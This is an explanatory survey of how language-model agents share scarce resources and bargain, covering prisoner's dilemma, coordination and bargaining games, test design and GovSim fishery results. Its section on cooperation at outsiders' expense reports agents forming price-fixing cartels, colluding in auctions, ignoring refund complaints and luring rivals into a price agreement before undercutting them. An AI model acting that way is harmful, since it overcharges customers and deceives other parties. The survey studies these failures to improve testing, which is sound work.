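# How language-model agents share scarce resources and bargain: testing them, explaining their failures and training them to do better

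## Scarcity, yielding and the games used to study them

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model acts on a person's behalf, such as by booking appointments, running computing jobs or haggling over a price. Often several agents with different users need the same limited resource. Researchers who study these situations take most of their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and some from older work on fisheries, pastures and other shared resources.

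*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a trial of agents in everyday work settings, describes four researchers who share a computing cluster for one night. Their work would take 288 million tokens, the small units of text that a language model produces, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for 40 test runs that a launch review depends on. Viktor wants 54 million to run ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 routine checks would take another 72 million, but he is willing to drop as many as necessary. Rosa's two-stage job would take 90 million, but Friday would suit her just as well.

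All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use up the budget in a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs each need about fifteen hours, so all 90 of them end unfinished. If Omar's and Rosa's agents stop their jobs, the budget covers Nadia's 40 runs and five of Viktor's ten experiments. A single agent serving all four users, called a coordinator, would only have to rank the jobs. Four separate agents, each starting with one user's request, have to work out which jobs to run by messaging each other.

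### What a prompted agent brings with it

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that repeatedly assembles the model's instructions, runs the tools it calls and feeds the results back until the task is done. A prompted, or "out of the box", agent acts in an environment on written instructions alone, with no training for that environment.

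The instructions for these games can be very short. The prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) contains a few lines of rules, the points for each combination of choices, the number of rounds, a record of the rounds so far, and a question asking which option the model chooses next. The options are labelled with neutral letters, so the model has to work out from the points which one is cooperative.

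Training shapes the model's behavior before a game begins. Its developers first train it to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, behave as they want and reason at length. Post-training may use examples of good answers, rewards for answers that people prefer, or reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. None of this requires a second agent with a different user, so the model's habits in sharing a budget may be by-products of training for something else. During a game, the agent can adjust to what it reads in the record, but the model itself stays the same.

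*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that a clever model will not necessarily cooperate or bargain well, because doing so is a separate skill, and that even competent actors can end up in destructive conflict because they cannot make believable promises, have different ideas of fairness, or misjudge what the other side can do.

### Restraint, coordination and bargaining

A resource is scarce when it cannot satisfy everyone who wants it at once. An agent yields when it takes less, waits, or accepts an option it prefers less so that another agent can get something. Yielding covers at least three abilities, though people often treat it as one ("being cooperative").

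Restraint is taking less than one could. Rosa's agent needs it because nothing on the cluster prevents it from running a job that could wait until Friday. Coordination is settling who goes first. If Omar's and Viktor's agents are both willing to make room but only one has to, they may both cancel their jobs and waste budget, or each may wait for the other to cancel until the budget runs out. Bargaining is agreeing on a division. The users would probably disagree about how many of Viktor's experiments are worth ten of Nadia's test runs, and goodwill alone would not give them a correct answer.

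An agent can have one of these abilities and lack the others. Two very modest agents, for example, have more than enough restraint but may leave half a budget unused when they share it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals instead. It calls a failure miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict when agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some and worse for none. Under this scheme, the researchers' four agents would be in conflict even if they all meant well and only mixed up the order. The scheme is sensible for classifying risks, but knowing which ability a particular agent lacked helps more in finding out why it failed.

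### Games of restraint

The best-known game here is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), it goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the points that Affonso used, and with the row agent's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

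| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 5 points instead of 3 if its partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner defects. Two agents that each pursue their own score therefore both defect and get 1 point each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If both cooperated instead, they would get 3 points each. That would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no such change is possible. In this game, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

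The order of the four payoffs defines the prisoner's dilemma. A player scores most by defecting alone, less when both players cooperate, less again when both defect, and least by cooperating alone. The exact numbers vary between versions, so average scores from different versions are not directly comparable. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), for example, uses 10, 6, 2 and 0.

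The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of *n* agents has an endowment *E* and either keeps it or pays it into a pot. The pot grows by a factor *m*, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who paid nothing. With *k* contributors, each share is *mEk/n*, and an agent that kept its endowment has *E* on top. The game is a social dilemma when *m* lies between 1 and *n*. Above 1, the group gains from every contribution; below *n*, the contributor gets back less than it put in. With four agents, an endowment of 10 and a factor of 2, one agent's payoffs are:

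| Other agents that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Keep | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

An agent always gets 5 more by keeping than by contributing. But each agent ends up with only 10 if all four keep, compared with 20 if all four contribute. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this free-riding from the problem in the stag hunt, another classic game, where joint cooperation is the best result for everyone and an agent holds back only because it doubts that the others will join in.

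In a common-pool game the agents draw on a stock, and what they leave behind can grow back. Take a lake that holds at most 12 tonnes of fish, with two agents and two harvests. In the first harvest each agent takes either 2 tonnes or 6. The remaining fish then increase by half, up to the lake's limit, and the agents split whatever is there in the second harvest. Their totals are:

| | Partner takes 2 | Partner takes 6 |
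|---|---|---|
| Take 2 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Take 6 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again, because the agent that grabs 6 tonnes gets the whole benefit, while both agents bear the lost growth. But if both agents take nothing at first, they waste as much as if they had emptied the lake. The lake is already full and cannot grow, so each agent ends up with 6 tonnes either way.

Common pools can also be man-made, like the tables at a town's restaurants. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Users do not always ruin a common pool. Ostrom, in *Beyond Markets and States*, the revised text of her 2009 Nobel lecture, argues that people who can talk to each other often harvest less than game theory predicts, and that users sometimes look after a resource better than a government would.

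### Games of coordination

In the next family of games, being generous is not enough. Two agents have to book the same time slot for a joint meeting, and their users prefer different slots. Game theorists know this as the Battle of the Sexes, after a 1957 story about a couple choosing between a prize fight and a ballet. With the payoffs from *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*:

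| | Partner picks slot A | Partner picks slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick slot A | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Pick slot B | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Meeting in slot A and meeting in slot B are both Nash equilibria, and both are Pareto-optimal. The agents get nothing if each insists on its own preferred slot or if each yields and picks the other's. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, picking its preferred slot with probability 10/17. They then meet less than half the time and average about 4.1 points each, well below the 7 that the less favoured agent gets from any successful meeting.

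If the situation recurs, the agents can choose slot A one week and slot B the next, which gives each an average of 8.5. Taking turns also works in the Battle of the Exes, a variant in which the agents have to avoid each other. Two agents choose between a better and a worse prize, and neither gets anything if they choose the same one. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) points out that taking turns at the better prize is the outcome that is both fully efficient and fair. It also distinguishes a version with simultaneous choices from one in which the agents move gradually towards their targets and can watch each other before committing. An agent that succeeds in the gradual version might still fail when choices are simultaneous.

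With more agents this becomes a crowding game. The standard example is the El Farol bar, which is fun unless more than 60% of the town turns up. Put ten agents and a server in its place, where the server works well for up to six users:

| | At most six agents use the server | Seven or more use it |
|---|---|---|
| Use it | 2 | 0 |
| Stay off | 1 | 1 |

Any outcome with exactly six users is a Nash equilibrium, because a user that left would drop from 2 to 1 and a seventh user would get 0 instead of 1. But there are 210 ways to choose the six, and the payoffs don't favour any of them. If all ten agents follow the same fixed rule, either everyone uses the server or no one does, which is a problem for agents that are copies of one model with identical instructions. They can randomise, but in the equilibrium where all ten use the server with the same probability (about 61%), each averages 1 point,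 the same as by always staying off. Taking turns would give each an average of 1.6.

### Bargaining over a surplus

A seller would accept as little as 60 for a used laptop, and a buyer would pay up to 100. A sale creates a surplus of 40, which is their total gain compared with no deal, and the price determines how they split it. If the seller's minimum were 110, there would be no surplus, and the right outcome would be no deal.

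In the simplest version, two agents each demand a share of 10 points without talking to each other. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

| | Partner demands 3 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Demand 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, including unequal splits. For example, an agent that expects its partner to demand 7 does best by demanding 3.

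An even split looks natural here, but it is harder to say what is fair when the game favours one agent from the start. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game with two possible agreements, one worth 4 and 1 to the two agents and the other worth 2 and 2. The first has the larger total, and the second is better for whoever does worst. Tossing a coin between them gives the highest product of the two expected payoffs, which is a third reasonable standard of fairness. Two developers could each build a reasonable idea of fairness into their agents, and the agents could still fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They also count the Battle of the Sexes as a bargaining problem, since its players want different agreements too. In practice, though, the game mostly tests coordination if the agents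 can only pick a slot and cannot make or reject offers.

### What changes when the game repeats

An agent that will meet its partner again can lose that partner's future cooperation by defecting. Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma is followed by another with probability *p*, which game theorists call the shadow of the future, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when *p* is 1/2 or more.

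The result depends on nobody knowing which round is the last. If both agents know that there are ten rounds, the tenth is an ordinary one-off game, and both should defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they should defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. This argument, known as backward induction, assumes a lot about what each player knows of the other's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even a slight chance that the partner is not playing this way can make it rational to cooperate for a while. Still, whether a prompt gives the number of rounds affects how defection should be interpreted. Affonso's prompt gives it, so an agent that defects from the start is playing as backward induction prescribes, whereas the same behaviour in an open-ended game may be a mistake.

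Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium, however long the game lasts. With a common pool, the agents may also get no second chance, because a lake with no fish left stays empty even if they later cooperate.

### Yielding too little and yielding too much

Scoring agents on niceness would be wrong because yielding more is not always better, as the bargaining table shows. Two agents that each demand 7 get nothing, but two that each demand 3 leave 4 points unclaimed. An agent that always demands 3 also hands 7 to any partner that asks for it. Such an agent is exploitable, meaning that a selfish partner can keep taking from it without losing its cooperation. Omar is easy-going, but his agent would still let him down if it cancelled all 40 of his checks while there was budget for some of them.

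Stastny and colleagues describe a basic trade-off between being hard to exploit and cooperating reliably with many kinds of partner. An agent that accepts any reasonable idea of fairness will reach more agreements, but a partner can exploit it by insisting on whichever idea suits that partner best. An agent that insists on a single idea of fairness avoids this, but can't reach agreement with a partner that insists just as firmly on a different one.

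Group totals can hide an unequal split. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two cooperators earn 6 points between them. A cooperator and a defector together earn 5, only one point less, but all 5 go to the defector.

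## Setting up a test: partners, instructions, comparison and score

In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and never in the last, so how cooperative it seems depends on which round the tester looks at. The tester also has to choose the agents' partners, the goal in their instructions, what they know about the length of the game, whether they can talk, and what to compare the result with. These choices can change the conclusion just as much.

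### Partners

Copies of the tested model are the easiest partners to arrange, and they are realistic if one company will run many copies of the same agent. But copies tend to do the same thing at the same moment. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on one strategy and then all defected at once, which ruined their scores. In another experiment, agents that managed job queues for a system with limited capacity, and had no way to coordinate, flooded it with requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Similarity can also inflate an agent's score. Two copies that always demand half of a prize will always agree, but that doesn't show how either would handle a partner that demands 70%.

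Playing different models against each other avoids this, but each result then describes a pair of models rather than one. Scripted players follow a fixed rule, such as "cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move". They give every model the same partner and show how each model responds. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, so its average score depends heavily on how many of the scripts are friendly. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection, so its partner's last move hardly affected its choice. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which a selfish partner could exploit.

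Affonso's own comparison shows how easily the effect of different partners can be mistaken for a difference between models. Its main finding is that 25 models behaved similarly in coordination and competitive games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). However, the nine most capable models played only with scripted players, with one trial per pairing in each game. The other 16 also played with each other and with copies of themselves, with five trials. GPT-5 Nano would probably score low with any partners. The 30-percentage-point gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models and its larger ones is less certain, because the two groups had different partners.

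The comparisons between generations are more reliable, since those models faced nearly the same mix of partners. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and an upgraded version needs to be tested again.

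People are the most realistic test partners for an agent that will haggle or arrange meetings with them, but they are slow and expensive, and no two sessions are alike. Affonso used averages from earlier experiments on people instead.

An agent that its developers tuned against any particular set of partners may have learned little beyond how to deal with those partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, which was designed around this problem. Its scenarios were mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted. Friends chose a pub, fruit merchants haggled, workers considered a strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Twenty-five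 teams wrote agent code around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and practised on public scenarios. The organisers then scored the agents in 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

The contest also varied who was in the majority. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent made up most of the group, to test whether their cooperation would last when a few others joined. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority and had to pick up the others' customs. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Several participants reported that their agents had done markedly better during practice, which suggests that the participants had fitted them too closely to the public scenarios. The design is worth copying, although a 2024 contest on a 9-billion-parameter model provides little evidence about current models.

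### The stated goal

Affonso's prompts don't give the model a goal, so they show what it does by default. But a low score may just mean that the model assumed it should collect as many points as possible. Telling an agent to pursue its own gain is closer to how people use agents, while telling it to pursue the group's gain tests whether it can cooperate when asked.

The ranking of models can depend on which goal the tester picks. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three small models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. Half of the prompts asked for selfish strategies and half for collective ones, using four synonyms for each so that no single word would decide the result. The table shows how often the strategies for a public goods game cooperated, averaged over every possible history of the partners'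 choices in a short game:

| | Collective instruction | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

Gemini comes last under the collective instruction. But when Willis and colleagues let groups of purely selfish strategies play each other, Gemini's strategies still produced a good total, while GPT's came close to the worst possible. Group size also mattered in a common-pool game, where Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of instructions, but reached only 50% efficiency in groups of 64, even when all of them were collective.

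A goal can also be competitive. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which models operate rival vending machines for a year. In the run that TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers, each model's mission was to make more money than the others. An earlier prompt, used for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, included a threat to shut down agents that fell behind, according to *Andon Labs*, a page in an online index to that model's system card. An agent with such a goal gains from a rival's loss even if it earns nothing extra, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if told only to earn well.

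Some prompts give the agent a strategy as well as a goal. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid for network capacity. Each agent received a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids, and paid its bid. Suppose two agents each value the full capacity at 2. In equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9.

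When the prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they moved to the equilibrium. When it asked for the highest total over several rounds, they became cautious and changed their actions slowly. They reached the best joint result with a third prompt, which explained that everyone would profit from lowering their bids together. It also advised them to signal by bidding low, to match low bids and to punish high ones.

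Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when the prompt spans several rounds and presents the game as non-zero-sum (one agent's gain need not be another's loss). For the bidding game, that conclusion seems to give the agents too much credit. The result shows that Gemini Pro could carry out a cooperative plan, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would have thought of one.

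### Rounds, talk and wording

If agents know which round is the last, their behavior in that round shows whether their cooperation depends on expecting more rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine of Affonso's games and then stopped completely. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. An average over all ten rounds would hide most of this difference, so testers should report cooperation for each round.

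Leaving the number of rounds out of the prompt does not create a neutral condition. Yao and colleagues found that it made play unstable, as if the agents were switching at random between short-term and long-term reasoning, and that the effect depended strongly on the model. Stating the probability of another round is clearer.

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes in five languages, using four models available in February 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents had a "cooperative" or a "selfish" personality, and only some knew the number of rounds. The paper doesn't settle how this knowledge affects cooperation, because it reports both that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more in English without it and that they cooperated more with it.

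Its findings on wording are clearer. In the Battle of the Sexes, agents prompted in French coordinated better than the others on all four models, and "selfish" personalities made coordination much worse. The second effect is a reason for caution about tests that assign personalities, because they partly measure how well the model plays a role.

Buscemi and colleagues also recast the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together. Cooperation stayed high. When the researchers asked about the story, the models recognised it as a prisoner's dilemma, so changing the story may not stop a model from relying on what it has read about a famous game.

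One way to deal with this sensitivity is to measure it. Buscemi and colleagues average the results in each language, compute the variance of those averages between languages, and then average that variance over the other conditions. They use similar scores for the spread between identical runs and for the difference between harsh and mild payoffs. Affonso guards against a smaller problem by randomizing the letters and order of the options in every trial. Otherwise, a model that tends to pick the first option could be mistaken for a cooperative one.

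Letting agents talk can improve or worsen results. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, the same team had each agent send one message before every choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages reduced Llama 4 Maverick's penalties in Arabic and in most English games but increased them in Vietnamese. GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in all three languages. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o coordinated better without messages, although the team ran fewer of these games and the results were unstable.

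Agents that cannot talk may still learn a lot from watching each other. Yao and colleagues found that groups of more than two agents cooperated when each agent could see every other agent's choice. When agents saw only the total, play became erratic, even though each needed only the total to work out its own payoff. A test report should therefore state what the agents could see as well as whether they could talk.

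### What to compare the result with

A cooperation rate needs a benchmark to show how well a group did. The strictest benchmark is the best possible plan, which doesn't always require everyone to cooperate. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, a group prevents a disaster if at least half of its members pay 1 each. Prevention is worth 2 to every member, and those who don't pay keep their 1. With four members, the total is 10 if exactly two pay, 8 if all four do, 4 if nobody does and 3 if only one does. Players using the collective strategies often paid when they didn't need to, and scoring them by cooperation rate would have counted those payments in their favour.

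A Nash equilibrium shows what competent, selfish agents could settle on, so it gives a reference point for judging whether a group has done better than that. This comparison is less useful in games with many equilibria, such as splitting a prize. It also helps to compare elaborate agents with a simple rule. In the Concordia contest, only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent", and some did significantly worse. For agents at work, the natural comparison is a coordinator.

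A fair comparison between models and people needs the same game, with the same number of rounds and the same information. Affonso compares the models' cooperation rates with the 37% that people average in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, but the models' rates pool ten different games, most of them repeated. People also behave differently when they will meet again.

To turn the best-plan comparison into a score, Willis and colleagues place a group's total payoff *U* between the worst and best possible totals:

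efficiency = (*U* − *U*<sub>worst</sub>) / (*U*<sub>best</sub> − *U*<sub>worst</sub>)

In the disaster game, efficiency is 1 if exactly two members pay, 5/7 (about 0.71) if all four pay, and 1/7 (about 0.14) if nobody pays. It is 0 if only one member pays, because that payment achieves nothing.

For a resource that can run out, testers also need to know whether it lasted:

survival rate = runs in which the stock never collapses / all runs

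The tester has to decide in advance what resource level counts as a collapse. The average number of rounds before collapse is also useful, because it distinguishes groups that fail at once from groups that almost last to the end.

The third measure is the Jain fairness index. If agent *i* receives *x<sub>i</sub>* and there are *n* agents,

*J* = (Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*)² / (*n* × Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*²)

It is 1 when all receive the same amount and 1/*n* when one agent takes everything. Take four agents that share a lake, where the best plan would yield 100 tonnes over the whole game and the worst possible total is 0:

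| Group | Catches (tonnes) | Efficiency | Lake survives | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.40 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Lopsided | 50, 20, 10, 10 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.65 |
| Greedy | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.20 | No | 1.00 |

For the lopsided group, the index is 90² / (4 × 3,100), or about 0.65. The greedy group scores as perfectly fair because all four agents contributed equally to ruining the lake. The timid group has perfect scores for both survival and fairness but catches less than half of what it could have.

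The index also doesn't account for what people need. On the computing cluster that Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa share, the sensible plan gives Nadia 72 million tokens, Viktor 27 million and the other two nothing that night, for a Jain index of only 0.41. Giving each user 25 million would raise the index to 1, but Nadia could finish just 13 of her 40 runs. When needs differ this much, it makes more sense to apply the index to how well each user's needs were met, for instance by counting Rosa's job as fully served if it runs on Friday.

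### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

These formulas count only the agents in the game, which is a serious gap when the agents are sellers. In the second game of Yao and colleagues, two agents choose quantities, and each earns its own quantity times 15 minus the combined quantity. A producer with no costs would earn the same if the market price were 15 minus total output. In equilibrium each agent chooses 5. The agents started there and by round five had both cut back to 3.75, which maximises their joint payoff. Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum. If the agents are producers, though, the buyers' side looks like this:

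| | Equilibrium | Agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 7.5 |
| Profit of both sellers | 50 | 56.25 |
| Buyers' surplus | 50 | 28.1 |
| Total | 100 | 84.4 |

Buyers' surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. When the sellers cooperate, they gain 6.25 and buyers' surplus falls by almost 22, but a score based on the sellers alone would still be the maximum.

Language-model agents readily cooperate in this way. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand competition, a pricing game in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents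 matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, since sellers with equal costs who compete hard should also end up at the same price, but one close to cost. Anthropic's post doesn't give the prices that buyers paid, so it is hard to say how much harm the agents did.

The auction experiment in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* used models from 2025. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit, and it could use a chat channel, but nothing suggested that it should coordinate with anyone. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and rated the conduct for illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more was 75% for Grok 4, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23% for GPT-4o. Some sellers took turns winning the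 best trades, which would count as excellent coordination in a turn-taking game.

These percentages should be read with some caution because they come from a model's reading of the logs and do not measure how much anyone overpaid. The prompt also told the agents that they were only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, so they may have assumed that legality was not their responsibility. The scheming continued even when sellers could not message each other. Claude Opus 4, for example, repeatedly arranged matching bids and asks with a buyer, with the other traders as the outsiders.

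Andon Labs has seen similar behaviour in its simulated shops, though models differ widely. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did, and that it made less money. In Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 later set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, but TechRepublic reports that it had ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Scoring agents by final balance rewards this behaviour, because refunds reduce the balance.

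Testers can fix this by adding the payoffs of customers and other outsiders to *U*, and by reporting them separately so that a gain for the agents cannot hide a loss for everyone else. If the tester doesn't know those payoffs, the margin between price and cost is a reasonable substitute. The test should also include some games in which the right choice is to reject a partner's offer.

A case from July 2026 shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rival models to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost each of them $1.50, then dropped its own price to $2.14. A score for keeping agreements would penalise Sol only for the price cut, which saved its customers a cent but still left them paying 64 cents over cost.

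## Testing restraint: harvesting a shared resource

Much of what researchers know about restraint in language-model agents comes from a fishing game called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse*, and other teams have since reused it with newer models and harsher rules.

### How GovSim works

Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every month has the same steps:

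1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the catches at once. If the agents want more fish than there are, it hands them out one ton at a time, at random, to agents that still want more.
3. A "mayor" announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and nobody can fish again.

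A run lasts twelve months unless the fish population collapses earlier. The prompt explains how the fish multiply and instructs each agent to maximise its own income over many months. It doesn't mention the twelve-month limit, so the agents can't plan to take everything in the last month. They first talk after the first month's catch, so they have to get that catch right without discussing it.

If each agent catches 10 tons, the group takes 50, and the other 50 double back to 100. The agents can do this every month and end the year with 600 tons. If each tries to catch 12 tons instead, the lake is empty in the third month:

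| Month | Stock at start | Caught | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 160 tons, so trying to take two extra tons each costs the group 440 tons over the year.

Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest total catch that doesn't leave a smaller stock next month. With a stock of *h* and a catch of *x*, this requires 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, so the threshold is half the stock. It is 50 tons for a full lake and 40 for a lake with 80 tons.

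Fishing at the threshold is safe but not always best. A lake that is down to 40 tons can supply 20 tons a month forever. But if everyone skips a month, it recovers to 80 tons. The group can then catch 30 tons, which lets the lake fill up again, and take 50 a month from then on. A good group therefore has to recognize when to pause fishing so the stock can recover.

GovSim papers usually report the catch per agent. A perfect score is 120 tons, and a group that empties the lake in the first month averages 20.

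### The original results

Piatti and colleagues tested groups of copies of one model, using models that were current in early 2024. They also gave the game two other stories, with shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners polluting a river. The arithmetic was the same in all three. Only five models ever kept a resource alive for twelve months, and the best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. The table shows survival rates for the five, with five runs per story:

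| | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen 110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The paper's headline result is that, averaged across the stories, no model survived in more than 54% of runs. Two models never lost the lake, however. GPT-4 Turbo never saved the pasture, although the right amounts to take were the same as for the lake. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the other stories are harder than the lake because the agents have to keep track of two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

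The two successful models also differed in how much their agents harvested, which survival does not measure. In the fishery, GPT-4 Turbo's agents caught 109 tons each, close to the maximum. GPT-4o's agents caught only 71 tons each, or about 6 tons a month when they could have taken 10.

Another experiment tested whether a cooperative group could cope with a selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, and then a newcomer joined with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. Across the three stories, survival fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell from 66 tons to 35. In one run that ended well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the others then persuaded it to take less.

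### Which models sustain the stock now

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o again survived every run, and so did DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's agents caught 119 tons each, while GPT-4o's fished as cautiously as before and caught 71. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, and the small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models lasted two months at most. A one-line hint about what happens if everyone takes more than the threshold saved several of the failing models, including GPT-4o-mini.

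The survival results closely match those of the original study, but the overuse scores don't. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents collapsed almost at once in both studies, yet their overuse score was 39% in the original and 100% in the second. Testers should compare papers on survival and catch, and leave out overuse.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in every run and averaged 96 tons per agent. Groups with three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents survived in only one run in three. With two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed in the first month.

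The first month explains much of this. If one agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10, the lake still recovers to 80, and the group gets a chance to talk. In one such conversation, GPT-4o-mini admitted that it had taken 20 tons to get ahead and agreed to take 10 in future. But four GPT-4 Turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini depleted the lake in every run, after less than four months on average. These results are less encouraging than Curvo and colleagues' conclusion that strong models can teach weaker ones to cooperate.

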